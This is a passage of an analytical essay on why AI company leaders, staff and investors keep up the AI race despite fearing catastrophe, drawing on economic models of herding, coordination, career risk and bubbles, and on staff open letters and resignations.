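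AI companies are more like the students who faced a wide range, since nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it. An executive might put the overall chance of catastrophe at 15% and still think the next model adds only a fraction of a percentage point, while the company is certain to gain the revenue from that model. The company can reason the same way about the model after that, and so can its rivals.

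Companies can set a definite threshold for themselves, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level, but they have little reason to believe that disaster starts exactly there. Such a threshold alone therefore doesn't deter them as the known threshold deterred the students. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a natural threshold is too uncertain, countries need to create their own penalties, like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which protect the ozone layer.

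### The limits of laboratory evidence

AI companies that fear catastrophe face both a prize for speed and the risk of a shared disaster. The race experiment includes only the prize, and the threshold experiments include only the disaster. A player who falls behind in the race is safe, unlike a company in the models of shared catastrophe, so the players had more self-interested reason to hold back than such a company does. They still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. However, they could harm only themselves, and some might have been more careful if a setback had also cost their rival money.

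The threshold experiments add up everyone's contributions, so one generous player can make up for a selfish one. This design suits carbon emissions better than AI, where extra caution at one company may not prevent a disaster at another.

The stakes were also tiny. Race players could lose at most a bonus of a few pounds, and the students risked €15 out of money the researchers had given them. Behavior at such low stakes can show that people copy rivals or react to uncertainty, but not how often an executive would accept a 10% chance of killing everyone.

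The players were anonymous, and the race was over in minutes. They had no employer who could fire them for losing, no investors waiting for a return, and no public reputation to protect. In a company, any of these pressures could push a decision towards speed or caution.

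## Why executives prefer to be wrong together

A few well-known people make such decisions at the leading AI companies, so it is fair to ask why they can't simply agree. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), a short post from April, Katja Grace names four who call AI a huge danger while apparently giving in to the race: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. They are rich and powerful, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Grace thinks that if all four wanted a pause, they could probably bring in the other people they need and work out how to verify it. Those people include China's leader, and she asks what exactly prevents the four from approaching him.

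The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony that openparliament.ca published. He thinks people at the companies are wrong that a halt is impossible, because the race would slow if nobody could get the huge quantities of computer chips it needs.

### Power on loan

A reader of Grace's post replied that most of the four hold borrowed power, a term from the writer Samo Burja. *Borrowed Power Vanishes When the Institution Does* defines this as power that comes with a position and that whoever controls the institution can take back. Owned power, such as skill, relationships and reputation, stays with the person. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis run their companies for as long as boards, investors or a parent company let them, and those backers may expect progress. Musk owns more of his power, but over time he too needs capital from people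 who expect growth.

Suppose a chief executive orders a pause, and a month later the board replaces them with someone who ends it. The executive has achieved only a month's delay and no longer has any influence over later decisions. Even an executive who cares only about safety might therefore prefer to stay and press for smaller precautions. But this reasoning can excuse almost any compromise, and an executive who never risks the board's disapproval can't know how much authority they have.

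Investors' power to dismiss a chief executive explains why no executive stops alone better than it explains why the four don't negotiate. Investors who would dismiss a chief executive for falling behind have less reason to do so if every rival stops too. They might still object, since the whole industry has raised money by promising rapid growth. But a chief executive can ask the board for permission to negotiate, and the distrust Cowen reports among Amodei, Altman and Musk may be the larger obstacle to a deal.

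### How copying protects a reputation

Boards and investors can't observe an executive's judgement directly, so they infer it from decisions and results and compare the executive with others in similar jobs. The economist John Maynard Keynes described the consequence for investors in *The General Theory* (1936): "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." He argued that a long-term investor who ignores the crowd looks rash to the committees and boards in charge of the money. Success only confirms their belief that the investor is rash, and they show little mercy if the investor fails in the short run.

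Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modeled this idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. They showed that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know. This reputational herding wastes information, but it is rational for managers who worry about their standing in the job market.

In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to make an investment, which will turn out the same way for both. Each manager is either able or not, and neither knows which. Each receives a private signal that the investment is good or bad, which is informative only if the manager is able. Employers later see both decisions and the result, but never the signals, and the managers care only about how able employers think they are.

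In an invented example, half of all managers are able and get signals that are right 80% of the time, while the other half get signals that are right 50% of the time. The investment starts with an even chance of success. Manager A decides first, and A's signal has a 65% chance of being right, the average of the two rates. The market will put A's chance of being able at 62% if A is right and 29% if A is wrong, so A does best to follow the signal. Everyone can then work out A's signal from A's decision.

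If A invests and manager B's signal is bad, the two signals cancel out, and B thinks the investment has an even chance of success. Scharfstein and Stein assume that able managers tend to receive the same signal because they respond to the same real evidence. In the extreme case, two able managers always receive the same signal, so if B's signal differs from A's, at least one of them is not able. The table shows the probability the market would assign to B being able if it took B's decision as an honest report of B's signal.

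| B's decision | Investment succeeds | Investment fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests like A | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Stays out | 13% | 53% | 33% |

If B stays out and the investment fails, the market puts the chance that B is able at 53%. That is only slightly better than the 46% B would get for failing alongside A, because the market knows that the same misleading evidence can fool two able people. If B stays out and the investment succeeds, B is wrong alone and the estimate falls to 13%. B therefore invests despite a bad signal. B would also have invested with a good one, so the market learns nothing from the decision and its estimate stays at 50%. B's employer loses money as a result. If success earns 100 and failure loses 160, B will make an investment with even odds even though it loses 30 on average.

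Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required able managers to make correlated errors. If the signals in this example are independent, B's reputation averages 45% whichever way B decides, so B has no reason to copy. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (2000), showed that this tie depends on a special assumption, which in the example is that the investment starts at exactly even odds. Suppose everyone initially gives the investment a 60% chance of success. After A's good signal and B's bad one, the chance is 60% again, and B will probably look right by investing. B's reputation then averages 48% if B invests and 42% if B stays out. B therefore copies A, even though their signals are independent and the investment loses 4 on average. In a long enough line of such managers, herding is certain to begin.

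Shared blame matters more once managers have some idea of their own ability. In the example with even odds, the herd breaks up if managers with good reason to trust themselves put their chance of being able above 67%. With independent signals, 55% is enough, so between those figures only shared blame keeps the herd together. Once the herd breaks up, some less able managers will contradict A just to look confident, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding". The heads of AI companies usually seem confident in their own judgement, so the model probably fits them less well than it fits a newly hired manager.

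Statistical herding is a more innocent kind of copying, in which a manager follows others because their decisions reveal what they know. An AI executive who sees several rivals release similar systems might reasonably conclude that the danger is smaller than it looked. An executive who copies to protect a reputation can still think that everybody is making a mistake.

### What being wrong alone costs

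A simpler example shows how much doubt a worried executive can overcome in this way. Suppose an executive's rivals are going ahead with a release. Being wrong alone costs the executive 10 in standing and prospects, being wrong in company costs 3, and being right alone gains 4. Being right along with everyone else changes nothing. If r is the chance that going ahead is wrong, the executive's average payoffs are:

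- Holding back: 4r − 10(1 − r)
- Going ahead: −3r

Holding back is better for the executive only if the risk, r, is above 10/17, or about 59%. If being wrong in company brought the same loss of 10 as being wrong alone, the threshold would be 42%, so shared blame raises it by 17 percentage points. For holding back to be better at a 10% risk, the gain from being right alone would have to be above 87 instead of 4, and Keynes's remark suggests that this gain is usually small.

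If the rivals hold back instead, an executive who goes ahead risks being wrong alone, and holding back is better once r exceeds 41%. When r is between 41% and 59%, the executive therefore does whatever the others do. Career risk alone can create something like a stag hunt among executives, even when their companies lose nothing by waiting. Joint restraint may be easier in practice, because if nobody releases the system, nobody finds out that it was safe. If executives who hold back together are never blamed for it, the 41% threshold falls to 29%.

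These thresholds assume that people survive to give credit and blame. If the error kills everyone, both the gain of 4 and the shared cost of 3 disappear. The cost of 10 remains, because an executive who holds back from a release that turns out to be safe can still be blamed. Career motives then never favor restraint, however large r is. When only some of the possible errors would kill everyone, the threshold lies between these two cases.

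| Share of possible errors that people would survive | Chance of error needed before the executive holds back |
|---|---|
| All | 59% |
| Half | 74% |
| One in ten | 93% |
| None | No chance is high enough |

The more an executive's doubts concern extinction, the less career risk discourages going ahead. Executives who hold back for fear of extinction do so to save their own lives, out of conscience, or because a law requires it, rather than to protect their careers.

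Warning the public while going ahead can also protect an executive's career. If the warning reduces the blame for a shared error from 3 to 1, the threshold for holding back rises from 59% to 67%, because going ahead has become safer for the executive. This could help explain why the same people issue warnings and release models. But a sincere executive who saw no way to stop the race would also do both, so doing both is poor evidence of cynicism.

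### Evidence from analysts and fund managers

Nobody has run such a test on the heads of AI companies, but there are detailed records of who follows the crowd in financial markets. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, used data from 1992–1994 and found that younger fund managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after performing poorly, and that they held more conventional portfolios. Kubik, Solomon and Hong (1999), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found a similar pattern among the analysts who forecast companies' profits. Older analysts published earlier and strayed further from the consensus.

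Age is an imperfect measure of job security, though. Older analysts also have more experience, and analysts who were bold and wrong may have left the profession earlier.

Awards provide a better comparison, because a winner's reputation rises suddenly while that of a similar analyst who just missed the prize stays the same. In *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, Yan (2025) compared award-winning analysts with runners-up of similar ability and found that the winners herded less afterwards. Yan argues that a strong reputation makes people surer of their own information and reduces the penalty for being wrong. In the executive's example, halving the penalty for being wrong alone lowers the threshold for holding back from 59% to 42%. Yan's model also predicts more herding when experts have highly correlated information, which is probably the case in AI because the leading companies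 train similar models in similar ways.

By Yan's reasoning, the famous heads of AI companies should be among the executives most willing to act alone. But executives who herd less are not necessarily more cautious. *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* compared analysts who placed third in an industry ranking, which made them "all-stars", with those who came just behind them. The new all-stars became more optimistic in their forecasts and recommendations, had more influence on share prices and had better careers. The study concludes that winners become more strategic and use their influence to bring in trading commissions. An AI executive with a secure reputation might likewise depart from the crowd by moving faster than it.

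A strong reputation also makes it easier to leave. In her dissertation, *Consequences of Winning*, Yan traced about 3,000 analysts and found that award winners were 30–40% more likely than others to become entrepreneurs. In AI, a respected dissenter who leaves to start a company may add another competitor to the race.

Career concerns can also favor caution. Guerrieri and Kondor's *Fund Managers, Career Concerns, and Asset Price Volatility* models investors who hire managers to choose between risky bonds and safe assets, and dismiss those who seem to know too little. When default is likely, managers without special information prefer the safe assets because choosing them makes dismissal less likely. Something similar could happen in AI after a serious accident that people survived. If executives came to think that going ahead would probably look like a mistake, the career concerns that had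 kept them racing could make them all slow down at once.

The first AI company to slow down might have more influence than its size suggests. Jegadeesh and Kim found in *Do Analysts Herd?* that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. Investors apparently realize that analysts herd, so they treat a move away from the consensus as better evidence of what the analyst really thinks. Similarly, outsiders would learn more about a company's doubts if it held back a system while its rivals released theirs than if it issued another warning.

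### Spending on AI while expecting a bubble

A financial crash, unlike human extinction, leaves people alive to assign blame, but a chief executive whose data centers stand empty will be one of many in that position.

The leaders of two of the biggest spenders have said publicly that they fear underinvesting more than overinvesting. A 2025 column by Edward Chancellor in The Sun Malaysia quotes Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, who said in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of investing too little was greater.

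Many executives who buy AI seem to feel the same pressure. *CEOs Say Yeah, AI Might Be a Bubble* (Wilkins) reports that the accounting firm KPMG US surveyed 100 chief executives early in 2026. A quarter thought there was an AI spending bubble, and 80% planned to keep spending on AI, so between 5 and 25 of them planned to keep spending despite seeing a bubble.

Even those executives weren't necessarily herding, since they may have believed that other companies were wasting their money while their own was spending wisely. In the same survey, 83% were confident that their own company would keep growing over the next year, while only 55% were confident about the American economy. Wilkins also describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 2,360 executives in nine industries, in which fear of standing out is easier to detect. Among chief executives, 94% said they would invest at least as much in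 AI in 2026 as in 2025, even if it didn't pay off. Western executives cited pressure or fear of falling behind more often than executives elsewhere did.

For fund managers, the career risk is easier to measure, because clients compare them with a market index. Chancellor reports that eight leading AI shares had risen nearly 30% since the start of 2025, while the rest of the S&P 500 index of large American companies had risen 8%. If those eight made up a third of the index a manager had to match, the index would have risen by about 15%, and a manager who avoided all eight would have trailed it by 7 percentage points. That manager might be right that the shares were overpriced and still lose clients before the price fell. In that case, a manager who bought them would have to guess when to sell to avoid a large loss.

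In Chancellor's column, the investment manager Charles Carter calls this a dilemma for active investors and says passive ones are "just prisoners", because an index fund has to hold whatever is in the index. If fund managers buy AI shares partly to protect their own jobs, AI companies can raise money more cheaply than their prospects justify, and the companies' executives answer to shareholders who need the companies to keep up.

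### Career risk and competitive loss

Pichai and Zuckerberg may have been right about their companies' interests. If a cloud computing firm doesn't build data centers and its competitors do, it can lose customers whether or not anyone blames the chief executive. Chancellor calls this a prisoner's dilemma and compares it with the telecoms boom around 2000, when European phone companies paid far too much for 3G licences because each feared being left without one. The companies' owners shared their managers' fear, so career concerns aren't needed to explain the bids.

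An invented example separates the two motives. A company is about to release a system that may be unsafe for its users. Delaying a safe system would lose the company 2 in sales, while releasing an unsafe one would lose the company 6 and other people 40. The executive's career payoffs are the same as before, and rivals are going ahead with their releases.

| Whose losses count | Chance of harm above which holding back is better |
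|---|---|
| Everyone's | 4% |
| The company's | 25% |
| The executive's own | 59% |

At a 10% chance of harm, the executive releases the system and the owners approve, because other people bear most of the harm. Making the company liable for that harm would change the decision. At 40%, the release is bad for the owners too, and the executive goes ahead only to avoid being wrong alone. The owners could change that themselves by promising not to punish a delay that later looks unnecessary. In both cases, the executive can truthfully say that falling behind is the greater risk without saying for whom. There is the same ambiguity in "If we don't do it, somebody else will", which Krueger gave the committee as one reason the companies continue.

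Executives who can't lose their jobs provide a partial test of the career-risk explanation. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't remove him, while Pichai is a hired chief executive. Yet they said almost the same thing about underinvesting. Zuckerberg may care about his reputation, but fear of dismissal can't explain his view, which suggests that executives with more control over their companies wouldn't necessarily spend less. Both men were talking about money, however, and an executive with Zuckerberg's control might still act differently on a doubt about safety.

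Comparing delays of secret and announced models is another way to tell the motives apart. Delaying a secret model loses the company as many sales as delaying an announced one, but embarrasses its executives much less. Executives who mainly feared for their reputations would therefore delay secret models more readily, while those who feared only competition would treat both alike.

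## Why employees who doubt stay, and what speaking together changes

Most people at an AI company have no public reputation that depends on a release and no authority over it. An employee who thinks the company is endangering everyone can leave, but they will certainly lose money by leaving and may not change anything.

### What an employee weighs

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the choice facing an OpenAI researcher who recognizes the danger. As the researcher sees it, OpenAI will probably destroy the world even if they quit, and if OpenAI shut down, Google would do it. Staying brings a six- or seven-figure salary and, if everyone survives, a share of the winners' fame and power. Yudkowsky and Soares think this reasoning explains less than cynics suppose, but they say some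 people at the labs openly use it. They quote Musk, who said in 2025 that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

Shares raise the price of leaving. Companies grant them in stages, and an employee who quits loses those that haven't vested, meaning those the employee doesn't yet own. Let G be the money lost by leaving, q the chance of catastrophe if the employee stays, d the amount by which leaving lowers that chance, and V what avoiding a catastrophe is worth to the employee. Only survivors can spend the money, so leaving is better when

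d × V > (1 − q) × G.

Suppose, for illustration, that G is $2 million and q is 10%. An employee who values their own life at $10 million and cares about nobody else should leave only if that would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 18 percentage points, which no single departure could do. But if leaving lowers the chance by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average. "I'm only one person" is therefore a good reason to stay only for someone who cares very little about strangers. Anyone else would have to believe that leaving has no effect or makes things worse.

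### When a replacement cancels out a departure

The usual argument is that the company would hire somebody else to do the same work, perhaps with less care. Whether it would depends on the labor market. When a researcher leaves the industry, employers bid up pay to fill the gap. Higher pay attracts more candidates, but it also makes employers hire fewer people. If a 1% rise in pay increases the number of suitable candidates by s% and reduces hiring by h%, the share of the departure that nobody fills is about

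h / (s + h).

If s is 1 and h is 0.5, the industry loses a third of the labor that a departing employee supplied. If suitable people are scarce and s is only 0.25, it loses two thirds. The replacement argument is fully right only if employers would hire the same number of people at any wage or if equally good candidates are unlimited. Rich AI companies may come close to the first condition. The second is more plausible for ordinary software engineers than for the few people who know how to run the largest training jobs. A researcher who moves to a competitor doesn't reduce the industry's total labor.

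The argument also fails when many people use it. Suppose a training run needs at least 80 of a company's 100 specialists. If nobody else is leaving, each specialist correctly concludes that quitting alone won't stop the run. All 100 stay, even if half of them want the run stopped. This is a stag hunt, in which quitting makes sense only for someone who expects at least 20 others to quit too.

OpenAI's employees once solved this problem. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless it brought him back, which it did within days. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites this as a staff letter that worked because it put pressure on the people in charge. But those employees were protecting the company and the value of their shares, whereas a threat to leave over safety would put that value at risk.

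Employees could also jointly refuse to do one kind of work. Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the danger comes from agents that run for days with hacking tools and no supervision, and that companies could stop developing them at almost no cost to their projected revenue. If so, a joint refusal could require little sacrifice from anyone. But OpenAI steers its research towards self-improving AI, so it would probably not treat long-running agents as a sideline.

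Mowshowitz expects employees to lose their leverage over time, partly because their replacements may soon be AI models, which companies can copy as often as they like. akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), July's open letter from AI company staff, includes a comment by Alex Cloud, who works at Anthropic. A year earlier, Cloud wrote code and asked Claude for suggestions, but now Cloud gives high-level instructions and Claude runs the experiments.

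### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge from enormous amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic because he believed in its safety efforts, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

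Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees have to stay for six before any vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly as early as mid-October and at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. He still had shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to make them more valuable.

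In his post, Coxon asked why people who fear extinction keep building AI, and he answered differently for each company. At OpenAI, he wrote, many "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly, which is the replacement argument applied to a whole company. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", its workplace chat program.

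He was kinder to Anthropic in interviews. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and didn't think it was cutting corners on safety, though he expected pressure to race would eventually force it to do so. He also told Axios there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was objecting mainly to Anthropic's decision to race, much less to how it ran its tests.

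Coxon urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" rather than keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". His proposed conditions included pacing agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some advances, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start with limits on recursive self-improvement. Such limits answer the replacement argument better than resignation does, because a rule that binds both companies also binds anyone hired to replace a researcher who quits.

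Three Anthropic safety researchers supported him publicly. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton called the account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger agreed about the danger and said Anthropic was "trying its best". All three still worked there when they wrote.

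The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* concludes that Coxon no longer found the argument about competitors a good enough reason to stay, while Hubinger still did. Another explanation may be that they had different jobs. Coxon's work made models more capable, and a careless replacement would add about as much capability as a careful one. Hubinger works on making models safe, so a weaker or less worried replacement could leave Anthropic's models more dangerous. Two people who agree on the risk can therefore both be right even if one leaves and the other stays.

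But some people stay in jobs much like Coxon's. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, commented on the July letter that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society" and that the ability to slow down would be prudent. His doubt is milder than Coxon's, but Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager in Anthropic's operations staff, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Neither of them explained in these comments why they stay, and Marks explained why companies continue but not why he stays.

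Employees who doubt probably stay partly because they hope to influence decisions. Resignations don't reliably show whether that hope is justified, because people whose advice is followed seldom resign. Some who left had held senior safety jobs. Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He now works at Anthropic, so his departure moved his influence to a competitor.

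People who leave can speak more freely, but they can't count on being heard. Coxon's post had over 115 million views within two days. Lichtenberg puts Leike's at 6.1 million and Sharma's at roughly 1 million, although both men were more senior than Coxon. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. By September, most Americans opposed new data centers near them, and people were more receptive to warnings about AI.

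### Why private worry stays private

A worried employee may stay silent because nobody else seems worried. Suppose seven people in a team of ten privately want to slow down, but none of them says so. Each sees nine colleagues getting on with their work and concludes that few of them share the worry. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The economist Timur Kuran described a related behavior, preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. When many people do this, pluralistic ignorance is likely to follow, though sometimes everyone sees through the pretense and still keeps it up.

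Small differences in how many others each person waits for can decide whether a group speaks. Suppose that in a team of ten, one person will speak regardless, a second will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, so that all ten end up speaking. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first speaks, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Silence is therefore weak evidence of how many people are worried, and one resignation can prompt several colleagues to speak after earlier ones prompted few.

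Agreement can also look wider than it is. Lichtenberg cites Kuran's work with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen whether or not the claim is true, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

Pluralistic ignorance seems unlikely to explain much inside Anthropic. An anonymous Anthropic signatory of the July letter wrote that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Pluralistic ignorance may explain more at OpenAI. Coxon thought many people there hadn't absorbed the stakes, but they could have given the same impression if they were worried and kept quiet about it. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote of feeling "quite afraid of all paths" without a negotiated slowdown soon.

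People at different companies have even less chance to learn what the others think. Private conversations help only partly. Suppose that, through friends, most OpenAI researchers learn that most Anthropic researchers want to slow down, and vice versa. Neither group knows that the other has learned this. That matters in a stag hunt, because each side will slow down only if it expects the other to trust it enough to slow down too. A public list of names gives both groups the same information and lets each see that the other has it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented on the letter that coordination becomes possible once people who want a slowdown, whether in China, in the United States or at a rival company, can see that the others want one too.

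### *Pacing the Frontier*

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Its signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They also say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the tools that deliberate pacing would require, but they don't ask any company to slow down now.

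On the first day, the list had 1,134 names. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and by 9 September there were 1,386. About four fifths of those signatories had signed by the end of the first day. If thousands of employees had been waiting only for others to go first, the count should have grown faster after more than a thousand had signed. Perhaps the organizers had already reached most of the people willing to sign, or the rest disagreed or saw no point in signing.

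Many signatories were very senior. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. But the signatories were a small share of all staff. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatories by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the Google signatories include people from other parts of the company.

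John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved. A "possible need" is as much as a reader can safely infer from the signatures. The public list shows that 1,386 people accept that the world may need a way to slow down, but it doesn't show how many of them want to use it.

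The comments show how far apart they are:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
- Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.
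- Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement", wary of regulatory capture and of what governments might do with AI.

Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Mowshowitz thinks the wording was deliberately vague and brought in people who would have refused to sign anything stronger. Soares, in a critique that Mowshowitz reprints, objects that a reader may take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while a signatory may mean human extinction. Both are right, because vaguer wording brings in more people but reveals less about what each of them believes. A company that wants to know whether its rivals would hold back learns more from one comment like Carroll's than from a hundred signatures without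 comments.

### Whether the crowd made signing safe

Signing a letter together can protect employees, much as reputational herding protects executives who make the same mistake together. If a company were willing to dismiss up to five employees for signing, a lone signatory would certainly lose their job, while each of 330 signatories, the number at OpenAI on the first day, would have a 1.5% chance of dismissal. Critics who suspect signatories of seeking regulatory capture or hype can also single out one person more easily than a thousand. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, responds to this suspicion in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* by vouching for the sincerity of every signatory he knows.

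At Anthropic, however, there was probably little career risk to remove. Its chief executive signed the letter, and within a day both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. Employees who signed were joining their boss in a request to the government, which is hardly defying the company. Anthropic also had by far the highest share of signatories, which is consistent with low career risk but also with Coxon's impression that people there take the danger more seriously. The counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

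Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 still withheld their names, and many of them worked at Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive had no obvious reason to punish those employees, so they may have feared future employers, online abuse or simply attention. Anonymous signatures add to the total but do less to create common knowledge, because colleagues can't tell who signed.

The stronger statements in September are a better test of career risk than the letter. Hubinger said under his own name that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. He could say this with little of the protection that comes from speaking in a group, though a senior safety researcher at a company that advertises its concern about safety has more freedom than most. An engineer on a product team, or at a company whose leaders dismiss the danger,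 might risk more by saying the same thing.

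## Staying in a boom that is expected to end

An employee who quits an AI company loses any unvested shares, but an investor who loses faith in the company can sell and keep the money. It is therefore less obvious why an investor would hold shares they think are overpriced. One reason is career risk, because clients leave fund managers who miss a rise. Another is that an overpriced share may keep rising, and anyone who sells early misses those gains.

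### Why informed traders don't burst a bubble

The best-known model of this behavior is in Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003). In the model, a new technology makes share prices grow faster than safe investments, and at first the companies' prospects justify the growth. At some unknown moment, prices rise above what the shares are worth, but they keep growing at the same rate because investors who believe in a new era keep buying. The bubble is the part of the price above the shares' real value.

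Professional traders notice the bubble one after another, and none of them can tell whether they noticed early or late. No trader is rich enough to burst the bubble alone. It bursts once a large enough fraction of them have sold, because the enthusiasts can't buy everything they sell. Traders who sell just before the crash earn the most, those who sell much earlier miss part of the rise, and those who fail to sell before the crash lose everything the bubble added.

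If all the traders knew when the bubble began, it couldn't last. They would also know the latest date it could burst, and each would plan to sell just before the others. That would bring the crash forward, so they would plan to sell earlier still, and so on back to the bubble's first day.

This reasoning fails when traders discover the bubble at different times. Suppose it takes six years for all the professionals to notice, and half of them must sell to cause a crash. After three years, half of them know about the bubble. But it takes six years before half of them know that half know, and nine years before half of them know that. The bubble never becomes common knowledge, however long it lasts. Abreu and Brunnermeier call the traders' difficulty in coordinating their sales a synchronization problem.

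### When to sell

A trader who waits a little longer earns the excess growth, which is the amount by which the price outgrows a safe investment. The trader also risks losing the bubble's share of the price in a crash. Selling is therefore better when

chance of a crash per year > excess growth per year / bubble's share of the price.

If excess growth is 10% a year and the bubble makes up 30% of the price, a trader should stay until the chance of a crash reaches about one third a year. At that point, staying one more month earns an extra 0.83% but carries a 2.8% chance of losing 30%, which is an average loss of 0.83%.

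Traders become less willing to take risks as the bubble grows. At the same 10% excess growth, a trader accepts a hazard of up to 100% a year when the bubble is a tenth of the price, but only 20% when it is half. (These are rates, so a steady hazard of 100% a year means about a 63% chance of a crash within twelve months.)

The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case. As before, the professionals take six years to notice the bubble, and half of them must sell to burst it. A boom stays justified for ten years on average before prices pass the real value.

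| Excess growth per year | How long each trader stays after noticing | Time from the start of the bubble to the crash | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 months | 3.3 years | 39% |
| 20% | 8 months | 3.7 years | 52% |
| 30% | 2 years | 5 years | 78% |

Faster growth makes staying more attractive, so the bubble lasts longer and the crash is worse. In the last row, five sixths of the professionals know that prices are too high by the time of the crash. A bubble also lasts longer when traders discover it more slowly. If they notice at sufficiently different times, their selling never bursts the bubble, and it lasts until it reaches some outside limit on its size.

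### How a small event can end a boom

The traders can't coordinate their selling, but anything they all notice at once can solve that problem. Abreu and Brunnermeier add to their model news that is unrelated to the shares' value. If traders expect each other to sell when such news arrives, they sell together, and the bubble bursts if enough of them have noticed the bubble by then. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, Levin (2006) attributes this to common knowledge, much as Morris and Shin do with the effect of central bankers' announcements.

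The event has to come as a surprise, because in the model traders have already allowed for a date everyone can see coming, such as Friday the 13th. Traders also have to agree on which surprises matter, which is another coordination problem. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that American trade figures moved share prices in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s traders ignored them and reacted to statements by Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank.

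If too few traders sell, their attack on the bubble fails and the boom gets stronger for a while. The sellers learn that fewer people had noticed the bubble than they feared, so they buy their shares back. If a safety scare doesn't cause AI shares to crash, investors could likewise become more confident, even though nobody has learned that the systems are safe.

### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

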